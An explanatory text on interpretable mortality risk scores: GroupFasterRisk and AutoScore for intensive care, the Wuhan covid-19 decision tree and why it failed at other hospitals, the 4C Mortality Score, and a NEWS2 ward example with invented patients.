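The designers of APACHE and SAPS made many choices by hand. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, describe how the designers generally picked variables with significance tests and combined them with methods such as logistic regression. The designers still had to decide how strict the tests should be, which passing variables to keep, where to put cut-points and how to turn regression weights into whole-number points.

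SOFA relied even more on judgement. *AutoScore* (Xie, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) cites it as a score built on expert opinion or consensus. OASIS relied less on judgement. A genetic algorithm chose its variables by repeatedly mixing and altering sets of them and keeping the best. Another search method, particle swarm optimisation, set the points for each tenth of a variable's distribution, and logistic regression converted the total into a risk of death.

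Zhu and colleagues wanted an algorithm to choose the variables, cut-points and points together, and to choose them better than these methods do. Their program, GroupFasterRisk, is the latest of three. The first, RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin introduced in 2017, used mathematical programming to search for the best whole-number points but was slow on large datasets. *FasterRisk* (2022) introduced a quicker approximate search, and GroupFasterRisk gives users more control over the result. Rudin, the critic of black-box models, helped write all three programs, so the team had a stake in showing that point scores can match black-box models.

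### How GroupFasterRisk builds a scorecard

The program starts with 49 candidate variables. Most are the lowest or highest value of a measurement during a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. The program places cut-points at set percentiles of each variable. For each cut-point, it creates a flag that shows whether the patient's value is at or below that point.

Several flags on one variable let the risk rise in uneven steps. The Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS) runs from 3 (deep coma) to 15 (fully awake). On the 15-variable card that Zhu and colleagues print, for example, a lowest GCS of 12 or below adds 2 points, 8 or below adds another 4, and 6 or below adds 4 more. A patient whose GCS fell to 7 therefore gets 6 points, and one whose GCS fell to 5 gets 10.

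To choose flags and weights, the program minimises the logistic loss, a penalty for poor predictions:

loss = Σ ln(1 + e^(−ys))

Here s is a constant plus the weights of all the patient's flags, y is 1 if the patient died and −1 if they survived, and the sum runs over all patients. For a patient with a predicted 90% risk of death, the loss is 0.11 if they die and 2.30 if they survive, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

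The user can limit the number of flags and the number of variables, and both limits matter. When Zhu and colleagues kept the settings of their 10-variable card but removed the limit on variables, the program produced a card with more than 20 variables, most of them with a single cut-point. Staff would have needed to collect twice as many measurements to fill it in.

Users can also impose monotonicity constraints, which stop the risk from moving in the wrong direction. If every GCS flag must have a weight of zero or more, a deeper coma can never lower the total. Without this constraint, the program gave patients with a GCS of 3 a lower risk than those between 3 and 6. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of training patients with a GCS of 3. Sedation may also have contributed, because it lowers the GCS of patients who are otherwise less ill. The main benefit of the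 constraints is that they make the card more believable to doctors, since they raised the AUROC at other hospitals by only 0.001 to 0.004.

A computer can't check every combination of flags because there are too many. The program first finds one good model with fractional weights. It then removes one flag at a time, uses the slope of the loss to shortlist replacements, and refits the weights with each one. It keeps any new model whose loss is within a tolerance the user sets. The result is a pool of different models that predict about equally well.

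The last step turns fractional weights into whole numbers. On the 15-variable card, the GCS flags have weights of about 0.21, 0.43 and 0.43, and metastatic cancer has a weight of about 1.07. Rounding these directly would give cancer 1 point and the GCS flags 0, which would remove the GCS from the card. The program therefore multiplies the weights by a constant before rounding and divides the total by the same constant when it calculates the risk. With a multiplier of about 9.3, the weights become 2, 4, 4 and 10.

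The program tries a range of multipliers and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It rounds the weights one at a time, choosing each whole number by its effect on the loss, so a weight doesn't always go to the nearest whole number. For example, if three flags usually occur together and each has a scaled weight of 1.4, rounding each to 1 would give a total of 3 instead of 4.2, while rounding one up to 2 gives 4.

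GroupFasterRisk chooses its flags together, unlike UFA, the flag-counting method for sepsis. A flag that repeats information from another flag hardly reduces the loss, so it is unlikely to receive many points.

People still make some of the choices in building these scores. Zhu and colleagues took their candidate variables from six existing scores and kept those with the highest AUROC when used alone. That ranking can undervalue a variable that is dangerous at both low and high values, although using the daily minimum and maximum separately reduces the problem.

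### Scoring one patient

The table applies the 15-variable card to an invented patient, a 68-year-old man on a ventilator after an emergency admission to intensive care. The ranges and points come from the printed card.

| Measurement in the first 24 hours | His value | Range on the card | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest temperature (°C) | 38.2 | 37.92 to 38.56 | 2 |
| Highest bilirubin (mg/dL) | 1.0 | 1.3 or below | 0 |
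| Lowest blood pH | 7.28 | 7.17 to 7.37 | 0 |
| Urine output (mL) | 900 | 701 to 1,146 | 5 |
| Age | 68 | 60 to 74 | 7 |
| Elective surgery | no | no | 12 |
| Highest heart rate | 124 | 119 to 152 | 6 |
| Metastatic cancer | no | no | 0 |
| Lowest GCS | 10 | 8 to 12 | 2 |
| Lowest systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 74 | 69 to 79 | 2 |
| Lowest breathing rate | 14 | 13 to 17 | 5 |
| Ventilation | yes | yes | 9 |
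| Highest blood urea nitrogen (mg/dL) | 40 | 23 to 64 | 5 |
| Lowest glucose (mg/dL) | 110 | 106 to 125 | 2 |
| Highest blood oxygen pressure (mmHg) | 95 | 116 or below | 6 |
| Total | | | 63 |

The key on the card converts the patient's 63 points into a 39.4% risk of dying in hospital. A doctor can also see that the largest contributions are 12 points because he did not come in for planned surgery and 9 for the ventilator. Without the ventilator points, he would have 54 points and a risk of about 20%.

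The key closely fits the formula risk = 1/(1 + e^(−(total − 67)/9.3)), except that about ten of its thirty printed totals appear to be one point too high. The error is too small to affect care, but finding it shows how easily an outsider can check a model of this kind.

The card's scoring of breathing rate is stranger medically. It gives no points for a lowest rate of 9.5 breaths per minute or below, so a patient whose breathing slowed to 5 scores less on that row than one whose rate never fell below 14. Zhu and colleagues criticise an unconstrained 40-variable card for the same fault, but they did not constrain breathing rate on the 15-variable card.

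The pH row is also odd. Normal blood pH is about 7.35 to 7.45, yet a lowest pH of 7.40 adds 2 points and a clearly acidic 7.20 adds none. For oxygen, only a reading above 378 mmHg scores zero, although a healthy person breathing ordinary air has a reading of about 100. Readings that high mean staff were giving a lot of extra oxygen, as they often do during surgery, so the row may partly identify patients recovering from a planned operation.

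These rows may reflect real patterns in the training data, but they are not medical advice. To correct them, the user can add a constraint and build a new 15-variable card in about 25 minutes on a laptop.

### Accuracy in Boston and at other hospitals

Zhu and colleagues built their cards from the records of 30,238 patients in MIMIC III who had stayed in intensive care for more than 24 hours. MIMIC III is a larger successor to the Boston database that Sheth used. They tested the method by five-fold cross-validation, choosing the settings again within each round. They then tested the finished cards on about 109,000 patients in eICU, a database of patients admitted to hospitals across the United States in 2014 and 2015. This was an external validation, because the Boston hospital did not contribute to eICU.

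| Score | Variables | AUROC, MIMIC III | AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | not available | 0.873 |

The MIMIC III column favours GroupFasterRisk because its cards were trained on other patients at the same hospital, while OASIS and SAPS II used points that their designers had fixed years earlier. The eICU column is a fairer comparison. The 10-variable card kept its whole lead over OASIS there, but the 15-variable card's lead over SAPS II fell from 0.041 to 0.015.

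Every score in the table that was tested on both datasets, old or new, has a higher AUROC on eICU than on MIMIC III. The eICU patients were evidently easier to rank, perhaps because the researchers included anyone who stayed more than four hours. The higher AUROCs therefore don't show that the new scores work better at other hospitals.

Extra variables also helped less outside Boston. Going from 15 to 40 raised the AUROC by 0.022 on MIMIC III but by only 0.005 on eICU. With the eICU gain, a hospital using the 40-variable card would have to collect 25 more values per patient to correctly rank five more of every thousand pairs of one patient who died and one who survived.

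APACHE IVa ranked the eICU patients slightly better than the 40-variable card, by 0.009. The card did slightly better on the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between PPV and sensitivity, scoring 0.495 against 0.489 for APACHE IVa. Zhu and colleagues stress that APACHE needs 142 variables, but many of these are alternative admission diagnoses, so the extra work is less than one would expect from the count. They could not calculate APACHE on MIMIC III because the score depends on the reason for admission, which was hard to extract from the records.

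Some patients were receiving comfort care only, meaning staff had stopped trying to prolong their lives. These patients' deaths could make a model look better than it is. Excluding them lowered the 15-variable card's AUROC on eICU from 0.859 to 0.853 and did not change the ranking of the scores in the table.

### Whether the predicted risks were right

Zhu and colleagues measured calibration mainly by the standardised mortality ratio, which is observed deaths divided by predicted deaths and is ideally 1. On MIMIC III the three cards had ratios between 0.99 and 1.00, compared with 0.69 for OASIS and 0.49 for SAPS II. SAPS II therefore predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred, which is not surprising because it dates from 1993 and treatment has since improved. The new cards also had the advantage of being trained on data from the same hospital as the test patients.

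For eICU, the researchers first recalibrated their cards on 2,000 of the patients, using isotonic regression, which assigns new risks to the totals without changing the order of patients. The 15-variable card then had a ratio of 1.00 for women and 1.05 for men. The ratios were 0.53 and 0.52 for SAPS II and 0.80 and 0.82 for APACHE IVa, but neither of these scores had been recalibrated in the same way.

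A supplementary analysis recalibrated all the scores, and the advantage largely disappeared. SAPS II now had ratios of 1.00 for women and 0.98 for men, and APACHE IVa had 0.98 and 0.99. OASIS did better than the 10-variable card on the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic, with 26 for women and 25 for men against the card's 59 and 103. This statistic compares predicted and observed deaths in ten risk groups and is lower when they agree.

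The good calibration on eICU is therefore mostly a result of local adjustment, which any of these scores can have. This also means that a hospital needs to check the risks in the printed key against a sample of its own patients, rather than simply copy them. It may have to print a new key, although the points can stay the same.

### The comparison with black boxes

Zhu and colleagues write that their models are as predictive as black boxes. In the abstract of the journal version, *Fast and interpretable mortality risk scores for critical care patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), they describe their aim as scores that are "as accurate as black boxes", but their results fall slightly short of that.

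The researchers ran two comparisons on MIMIC III. In one, they trained random forests, two kinds of boosted trees, logistic regression and explainable boosting machines on the variables that OASIS uses. An explainable boosting machine is a boosted model that learns a separate curve for each variable, which a reader can plot and inspect. In the other comparison, they trained the same methods on all 49 candidate variables and compared them with the 40-variable card.

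Random forests had the highest AUROC and the highest area under the precision-recall curve both times. The paper plots the forests' results without printing their values, so it gives no exact figure for their lead. An AUROC lead of 0.01 would mean one more correctly ordered pair in every hundred, about the same as APACHE IVa's lead over the 40-variable card on eICU. It would be safer to describe the point scores as "nearly as accurate" as the forests than "as accurate".

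The models differ much more in size. Zhu and colleagues measure size by counting the coefficients in a card and the splits in all the trees of a forest. The forests had about a million parameters, the boosted trees and explainable boosting machines about a thousand, and the GroupFasterRisk cards at most 82. At one parameter per second, checking a card would take under a minute and a half, and checking a forest would take about eleven and a half days.

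Another test suggests that the choice of variables explains part of the new scorecards' success. Zhu and colleagues trained logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and explainable boosting machines on the 14 variables that GroupFasterRisk had picked. Every method did better with these variables than with those of OASIS. A hospital that prefers a black box could therefore use GroupFasterRisk to decide what to measure.

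### Why AutoScore did worse

AutoScore, the program that Xie and colleagues introduced, also produces point scores from hospital records, but by a simpler route.

1. A random forest ranks the variables by how much they reduce impurity across its trees.
2. The program cuts each continuous variable into five ranges, by default at the 5th, 20th, 80th and 95th percentiles.
3. A logistic regression gives each range a weight. The program makes the lowest-risk range of each variable the reference, with no points, and fits the regression again so that all the other weights are positive.
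4. It divides every weight by the smallest one and rounds to the nearest whole number.
5. The user looks at a chart of AUROC against the number of variables and decides where to stop.
6. A doctor can then move the cut-points to more familiar values, after which the program recalculates the points and tests the score on patients it has not used.

Xie and colleagues tested AutoScore on 44,918 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC III. A nine-variable score performed about as well as a logistic regression on all 24 candidate variables, with an AUROC of 0.780 compared with 0.778.

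In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, AutoScore did worse than GroupFasterRisk at every number of variables. They attribute this to how AutoScore divides each weight by the smallest one and rounds the result. If the smallest weight is 0.30 and another is 0.44, the larger one becomes 1.47, which rounds to 1, so the two flags get the same points even though one weight is about 47% larger. GroupFasterRisk would look for a multiplier that gives them different points. The fixed percentiles may also worsen AutoScore's performance, because they put the middle 60% of patients in a single range.

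However, AutoScore's AUROC was sometimes below 0.5, which is suspicious because it means that patients with higher scores were less likely to die. Crude rounding makes a score less precise but should not reverse its direction. Dividing by a negative weight would reverse it, but AutoScore repeats its regression to prevent negative weights. The comparison may therefore have used AutoScore in a way its designers did not intend, or on data it could not handle.

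Xie and colleagues' AUROC of 0.780 is a more reasonable guide to what AutoScore can do. It is still 0.033 below that of the 10-variable GroupFasterRisk card, but the two studies selected patients differently. Xie and colleagues also used first-day averages instead of extremes, and their candidate variables did not include the GCS, urine output or ventilation, all of which are scored on the card above. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from the algorithm.

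### Choosing among equally good cards

GroupFasterRisk can produce several cards in one run, and the extra cards add almost no time. Ten cards with ten variables each took 16.5 minutes, and three took 17.2. The cards have a similar loss, so a hospital can choose between them on other grounds. For example, two rows of the 15-variable card above need an arterial blood sample, and a unit that does not take one from every patient might prefer a card without those rows.

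This freedom also limits what a doctor can learn about disease from a card. If one card includes glucose and an equally accurate one omits it, the omission does not mean that glucose is unimportant.

In *A novel interpretable machine learning system to generate clinical risk scores*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2022) used a large set of good models to choose variables for AutoScore. They studied 388,576 emergency admissions to Singapore General Hospital, and 16.5% of patients died or had an unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge. After fitting the best logistic regression on 41 variables, they generated 350 others whose loss was at most 5% higher. They ranked the variables by their importance across all 350.

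AutoScore's usual random forest ranked metastatic cancer 16th, while the new ranking, averaged across the 350 models, placed it second. One likely reason is that impurity-based rankings favour variables with many possible cut-points, and a yes-or-no variable has only one. A six-variable score had an AUROC of 0.739 with the forest's ranking and 0.756 with the new one. With the forest's ranking, it took 16 variables to reach 0.759. A poor choice of variables can therefore make a simple score less accurate than it could be, and researchers may wrongly blame its simplicity.

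### Small samples, old records and a recent use

GroupFasterRisk needs a lot of data. Zhu and colleagues also trained cards only on MIMIC III patients with a particular disease. They trained a 40-variable card on 3,505 patients with sepsis, about seven times as many patients as in the UFA study. On eICU patients with sepsis, this card had an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.734 for OASIS and 0.794 for the card trained on all 30,238 patients. The sepsis card probably did worst because it overfitted.

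The scores performed worse on held-back patients when there were more candidate cut-points to choose from. With five ranges per variable, the average AUROC was 0.847 on the training patients and 0.840 on held-back patients. With 100 ranges, it was still 0.847 on the training patients but fell to 0.828 on held-back patients.

Both databases come from the United States, and the MIMIC III patients entered intensive care between 2001 and 2012. Treatments have changed since then, and some rows on the card, such as ventilation, depend directly on doctors' decisions. If doctors now put fewer moderately ill patients on ventilators, those who are ventilated will be sicker, and 9 points for ventilation may be too few.

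The cards also use the worst values from the first 24 hours, so they suit assessing a patient after a day in intensive care, or comparing units, but can't help a doctor decide whom to admit. Zhu and colleagues suggest that nurses and doctors could use the cards at the bedside, but did not test this with any of them. They trained and tuned the competing machine-learning models with the same procedure as their own cards, which is fair in principle, though the AutoScore result shows that a competing method can still go wrong when another team runs it.

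In *Risk Factors and Prediction Models for Early and Long-Term Mortality*, Mahesh, Du and colleagues (2026) later used FasterRisk to predict death within 90 days of surgery to implant a pump that supports a failing heart. They had data on 20,914 patients from a registry, of whom 2,221 died, and built the score on 80% of these patients. The score uses seven variables known before the operation, including age and previous heart surgery, and runs from 0 to 12 points. The printed formula gives a risk of about 4% at 0 points and 75% at 12.

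The AUROC was 0.69 on the patients used to build the score and 0.67 on the rest, so the score did not overfit much, but it ranks patients only moderately well. Survival may depend heavily on events during or after the operation, such as bleeding, strokes and kidney failure. Mahesh and colleagues did not train a black-box model on the same patients, so it is unclear whether one could have done better with the same seven variables.

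## Two simple rules for predicting COVID-19 deaths and how they fared at other hospitals

In 2020 two teams published rules for predicting which hospital patients with covid-19 would die, both simple enough to use without a computer. Yan and colleagues, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, used data from patients in Wuhan, China, to build a decision tree with three blood measurements. A British team developed a point score with eight variables. The tree performed poorly when other researchers tested it elsewhere, while the score has mostly kept its original accuracy.

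### A tree built from 73 blood markers

Yan and colleagues built the tree from the records of 375 patients at Tongji Hospital, 174 of whom died, according to *Do not forget interaction* (Zhou, Chen and Lei, 2020), which reuses the data. They started with 73 blood markers, according to *An Artificial Intelligence Model to Predict the Mortality of COVID-19 Patients*. To choose among them, they trained XGBoost models in 100 rounds of five-fold cross-validation, ranked the markers by how much they contributed to the predictions, and kept the top three. They used these black-box models only to select the markers, then fitted a single small tree to the three.

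Lactate dehydrogenase (LDH) is an enzyme that leaks out of damaged tissue. C-reactive protein (CRP) rises with inflammation. Lymphocytes are white blood cells whose share of all white cells tends to fall in severe covid-19. The tree uses them in this order:

1. If LDH is 365 units per litre or more, predict death.
2. Otherwise, if CRP is below 41.2 mg/L, predict survival.
3. Otherwise, predict survival if lymphocytes make up more than 14.7% of white cells, and death if they do not.

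The team tested the tree on 110 later patients from the same hospital, 13 of whom died. It predicted 16 deaths, including all 13 that occurred, so it was correct for 107 of the 110 patients. But 13 deaths are very few, and refitting the tree 1,000 times, each time on a random 70% of the original patients, gives trees that predict anywhere from 8 to all 13 of them.

The researchers also reported that the tree could predict the outcome about 10 days ahead with 90% accuracy, a claim that Chronicle.lu, a Luxembourg news site, repeated. An average lead of 10 days is less useful than it sounds, because it can include survivors, for whom it measures time before discharge rather than advance warning of death. Zhou and colleagues calculate a similar figure for a model of their own by averaging over all the patients it classified correctly, including survivors.

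Zhou and colleagues' other results should have raised suspicion, because few diseases allow a single blood test to rank patients so well. In the Wuhan data, LDH alone had an AUROC of 0.957, and adding the other two markers raised it only to 0.966.

### Results in other countries

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published replies from teams in the Netherlands, France and the United States that had tested the tree on their own patients. Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues later reran the tree on the Chinese, Dutch and French data (*Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19*, 2022). Makhija, Bhatia and colleagues tested it at two hospitals in Delhi (*Challenges in the application of a mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, 2021).

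| Patients | Died | Deaths predicted correctly | Survivors predicted correctly | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 154 of 344 | 144 (94%) | 152 of 190 (80%) | 79% | 0.868 |
| Netherlands | 61 of 305 | 53 (87%) | 97 of 244 (40%) | 27% | 0.633 |
| France, intensive care | 42 of 116 | 39 (93%) | 13 of 74 (18%) | 39% | 0.552 |
| Delhi | 25 of 120 | 22 (88%) | 62 of 95 (65%) | 40% | 0.766 |

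The counts in the first three rows are reconstructions. Chatterjee and colleagues report a "sensitivity" of 0.924 and a "specificity" of 0.265 for the Dutch patients. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of the two, which would be 0.594, but they report 0.633. The figures make sense as predictive values, meaning that the tree was right for 92.4% of the patients it predicted would live and 26.5% of those it predicted would die. Treating them as predictive values reproduces the reported AUROC in all three countries. The Delhi AUROC is also the average of sensitivity and specificity.

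The tree still correctly predicted about nine in ten deaths everywhere, but it also predicted death for many people who recovered. In the French intensive-care units, it predicted that 100 of the 116 patients would die, and 42 did. Age alone did better than the tree in the Netherlands (AUROC 0.775) and probably in France (0.645), although the French difference could be due to chance.

The table suggests that the Delhi and Dutch results agree, although Makhija and colleagues thought they were opposite because the tree seemed good at predicting death in Delhi and poor at it in the Netherlands. The Delhi team counted how many of the deaths the tree had predicted, while the Dutch figures probably describe how many of the predicted deaths occurred. In Delhi, too, most of the predicted deaths did not occur.

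The American team found the tree unusable on patients from 12 hospitals in New York, according to the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods in Combating Pandemics* (2021). Yan's team published a five-page reply to its critics in the same journal, with the same title as the American note, *External validation demonstrates limited clinical utility of the interpretable mortality prediction model* (2021).

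### Blood taken too late

Doctors would want to use the tree when a patient arrives, but Yan and colleagues trained it on the last available blood sample. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) assessed an early version of the tree and criticised the use of last samples in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review of 66 models. Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2021) also describe the samples as the final ones at discharge in *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients*.

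Suppose two men arrive at hospital, each with an LDH of 340. One recovers, and his LDH is 210 on the day he goes home. The other gets worse, and his LDH is 800 the day before he dies. A tree that uses their last samples classifies both correctly, because its threshold of 365 lies between 210 and 800. But it could not have distinguished the two men on the day they arrived, when the doctor needed the prediction.

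Late samples therefore make it easy to separate patients who die from those who recover. In *Time-to-Death Longitudinal Characterization of Clinical Variables and Longitudinal Prediction of Mortality*, a model that also uses LDH, CRP and lymphocytes had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.99 in the last four days before death, but only above 0.70 five to ten days before. Its predictions from admission were relatively poor.

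The foreign data fit this explanation. The median Wuhan survivor in Chatterjee and colleagues' data had an LDH of 251, a CRP of 19 and 24% lymphocytes, and passed every cut-point easily. The median Dutch survivor had an LDH of 314, a CRP of 66 and 15% lymphocytes. A patient with those values fails the CRP test, and the tree predicts survival only because the lymphocyte percentage is a fraction of a point above the final cut-point. The median French survivor had an LDH of 389, so the tree wrongly predicted death for more than half of that group at its first step.

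The same problem appeared in Delhi, where the tree correctly predicted survival for 91% of survivors with mild illness, 74% of those with moderate illness and only 33% of those with severe illness. The tree was identifying patients who were very ill at the time of the blood test, many of whom later recovered.

### Patients the Wuhan data left out

Timing does not explain everything, since the model in *An Early Warning Tool for Predicting Mortality Risk of COVID-19 Patients* was built from admission values in the same Wuhan data and still had an AUROC of 0.97.

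Another likely cause is the choice of patients. Wynants and colleagues point out that Yan's team excluded anyone still in hospital when the study ended. In a new epidemic, these are often people who have been ill for weeks without clearly improving or declining, and whose outcome is hardest to predict. Excluding them leaves mostly patients who quickly died or recovered, and helps to explain why 46% of the training patients died, a far higher rate than in the Netherlands or Delhi.

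The high death rate among the Wuhan patients also raised the tree's PPV. If the tree had kept its Wuhan sensitivity and specificity in the Netherlands, where 20% of patients died, its PPV would have fallen from 79% to about 54%. It actually fell to 27%, so the lower death rate accounts for roughly half of the drop. The rest occurred because the tree wrongly predicted death for many survivors.

Bai and colleagues avoided the timing problem with a random forest that used five blood measurements from admission. They trained it on 1,352 patients at another Wuhan hospital, where its AUROC was 0.99. However, they repeated the random split into training and test patients at least 15,000 times to find the most accurate model, which favours splits on which a model scores well by chance. On 81 patients in Würzburg, Germany, its AUROC was 0.85, but only nine of them died, so this estimate is imprecise.

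Laboratories also measure LDH in two ways, and the results are not interchangeable. Makhija and colleagues think Yan's hospital probably used a kit with a normal range of 135 to 250. The kit in Delhi had a normal range of 240 to 480, so a reading of 365, well above normal in Wuhan, would be in the middle of the normal range in Delhi. The Delhi team had to convert its readings before using the tree. It also had to exclude 721 of its 841 patients, most of whom had not had all the necessary tests.

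### How the 4C score turns measurements into points

The other rule, the 4C Mortality Score, is named after the Coronavirus Clinical Characterisation Consortium. In *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020) built it from the records of 35,463 patients at 260 hospitals in England, Scotland and Wales. Of these patients, 32.2% died. All the measurements came from the day of admission.

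The researchers began with 41 candidate variables and dropped those with many missing values. LDH would have been a poor choice for a British score because British hospitals do not routinely measure it at admission. The team then fitted a generalised additive model, which adds up a smooth curve for each measurement instead of multiplying the measurement by a fixed weight. The curve for age, for example, shows how the risk of death changes as patients get older. The team found that eight variables were enough for good predictions.

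The researchers next examined the curves and used a published method to choose cut-points. Finally, they used penalised logistic regression to weight each range and scaled the weights to whole-number points.

| Variable | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | under 50: 0; 50 to 59: 2; 60 to 69: 4; 70 to 79: 6; 80 or over: 7 |
| Sex | female: 0; male: 1 |
| Other chronic illnesses | none: 0; one: 1; two or more: 2 |
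| Breaths per minute | under 20: 0; 20 to 29: 1; 30 or more: 2 |
| Blood oxygen saturation | 92% or more: 0; below 92%: 2 |
| Glasgow Coma Scale | 15: 0; below 15: 2 |
| Urea (mmol/L) | under 7: 0; 7 to 14: 1; over 14: 3 |
| CRP (mg/L) | under 50: 0; 50 to 99: 1; 100 or more: 2 |

Suppose a 79-year-old man has diabetes and is fully awake. He breathes 24 times a minute and has an oxygen saturation of 90%, a urea of 8 and a CRP of 120. He scores 14 points, putting him in the "high risk" group, where 31.4% of patients died. If he were 80, he would score 15 and be in the "very high risk" group, where 61.5% died.

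The jump comes mostly from the width of the groups. By the printed counts, about 42% of patients with 13 or 14 points died, compared with 55% of those with 15 or 16. A doctor should therefore look at the patient's total and not just the group's name.

### The margin over XGBoost

Knight and colleagues tested the finished score on 22,361 patients who entered the study between 21 May and 29 June 2020, after the score was built. They also trained an XGBoost model as a black-box benchmark. It used all the candidate variables with enough data, including individual illnesses, whereas the score uses only the number of illnesses.

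| Model | AUROC, patients used to build it | AUROC, later patients | Brier score, later patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | 0.786 | 0.767 | 0.171 |
| XGBoost | 0.796 | 0.779 | 0.197 |

XGBoost's AUC was 0.012 higher on the later patients, meaning it correctly ranked about 12 more pairs in every 1,000. This gap is the combined effect of using fewer variables, cutting them into ranges and rounding the weights.

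The point score did better than XGBoost on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. Giving every patient the average risk of 30.1% would produce a Brier score of 0.210, so XGBoost's 0.197 is poor for a model that ranks patients fairly well. Its predicted risks must have been badly calibrated. The researchers trained it to minimise the number of wrong yes-or-no answers, which does not reward accurate risks, and they do not report recalibrating it. The Brier scores are therefore not good evidence that black boxes estimate risk less accurately.

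The 4C score itself was very well calibrated. It predicted that 30.1% of the later patients would die, and 30.1% did. The calibration slope was 1.0.

Of the 1,650 patients who scored 3 points or fewer, 20 (1.2%) died. Knight and colleagues suggest that such patients might not need a hospital bed, but they made up just 7.4% of admissions. Only 38% of the patients who died scored 15 or more, so the score can't classify most patients as clearly safe or clearly dying.

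### Later tests of the 4C score

The 22,361 later patients came from the same national study as the first group and mostly from the same months of the pandemic, so testing the rules on them was not strictly an external validation. The AUROC was 0.77 in the north of the country and 0.76 in the south, and it was higher in each ethnic minority group than in white patients.

Tests on patients outside the original study have also gone fairly well, with several AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.84. Predicting deaths is harder in intensive care. In one group of intensive-care patients, 36% of whom died, nine covid-19 models including the 4C score had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.70, partly because doctors had already selected the sickest patients, who are more alike than patients in a general intake.

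The score's published death rates date from the first half of 2020, before vaccines. Knight and colleagues warn that the score could perform differently in groups with a lower risk of death, so a hospital would need to recalibrate it for vaccinated patients or a milder variant. Such changes might affect the ranking of patients less than the predicted risks, because age and low oxygen would probably still be dangerous.

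Knight and colleagues also tested 15 existing scores on their later patients, including one that another Chinese team had built in Wuhan from age, LDH, lymphocytes and oxygen saturation. This score is a useful comparison with Yan's tree because Wynants and colleagues found no fault with the timing of its measurements. However, its developers had only 299 patients and excluded those still in hospital. Its AUROC fell from 0.98 in China to 0.73 in Britain. Small samples and a poor choice of patients can apparently make a score predict much less well elsewhere, even when the blood tests were taken on the right day.

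The British team handled unfinished cases differently. They included only patients admitted at least four weeks before the data cutoff, which gave most of them time to die or go home. They counted the 3.3% with no recorded outcome as survivors, which may have hidden a few deaths but kept the slow and uncertain cases in the data. The risk of overfitting was also much lower, because the patients used to build the score included 11,426 deaths, compared with Yan's 174.

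### What a reader could see in the tree

Nobody could have found the timing fault by reading the tree. High LDH, high CRP and low lymphocytes are all plausible danger signs in covid-19, and the cut-points don't show when staff took the blood. Even Makhija and colleagues, whose team included several hospital doctors, described the tree as using measurements from the day of admission. Wynants and colleagues identified the problem from how the researchers had collected their data, a check they could also have made on a black-box model.

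A laboratory specialist would ask which test kit the LDH threshold of 365 referred to, and Reeve and Twomey raised this in the journal. A doctor might also wonder why the tree ignores age, which alone had an AUROC of 0.833 in the Wuhan data. But asking about age would not have led directly to the fault, since Yan's team was choosing among blood markers.

The tree's simplicity was more useful once other hospitals had their own data, because anyone with the three measurements could test it without asking Yan's team for software and see where it went wrong. In France, much of the failure came from the LDH cut-point of 365, which was below the level of a typical survivor in intensive care.

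## Early-warning scores for patients on hospital wards

The intensive-care cards and covid-19 rules make one prediction per patient, from data at admission or from the first day. Patients on general wards need repeated predictions, because someone who is stable in the morning can be in danger by evening. Nurses therefore measure vital signs several times a day, and an early-warning score turns each set of measurements into a number that shows when to call for help.

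The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is a point score that the Royal College of Physicians launched in Britain in 2012. British hospitals were using many different scores, and the college wanted them all to use the same one. Most National Health Service hospitals had adopted NEWS by the time the college revised it, according to the college's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) is an older, similar point score that does not include whether the patient is receiving oxygen.

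### Scoring one patient with NEWS2

The table lists the invented ward patient's temperature (35.7°C) and breathing rate (23 breaths per minute), along with the other observations that the revised score, NEWS2, requires. The points come from the college's chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

| Measurement | Points by range | Her value | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 8 or fewer: 3; 9 to 11: 1; 12 to 20: 0; 21 to 24: 2; 25 or more: 3 | 23 | 2 |
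| Blood oxygen saturation | 91% or less: 3; 92 to 93%: 2; 94 to 95%: 1; 96% or more: 0 | 95% | 1 |
| Air or oxygen | air: 0; extra oxygen: 2 | air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 90 or less: 3; 91 to 100: 2; 101 to 110: 1; 111 to 219: 0; 220 or more: 3 | 104 | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 40 or less: 3; 41 to 50: 1; 51 to 90: 0; 91 to 110: 1; 111 to 130: 2; 131 or more: 3 | 96 | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert: 0; newly confused or not fully awake: 3 | alert | 0 |
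| Temperature (°C) | 35.0 or less: 3; 35.1 to 36.0: 1; 36.1 to 38.0: 0; 38.1 to 39.0: 1; 39.1 or more: 2 | 35.7 | 1 |
| Total | | | 6 |

None of her measurements is alarming alone, but a total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent response. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires the nurse to inform the medical team immediately, request an urgent assessment and repeat the observations at least hourly. If her breathing rate rose from 23 to 25 breaths a minute, her total would reach 7, and the college's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) would require a response team that includes staff with critical-care skills.

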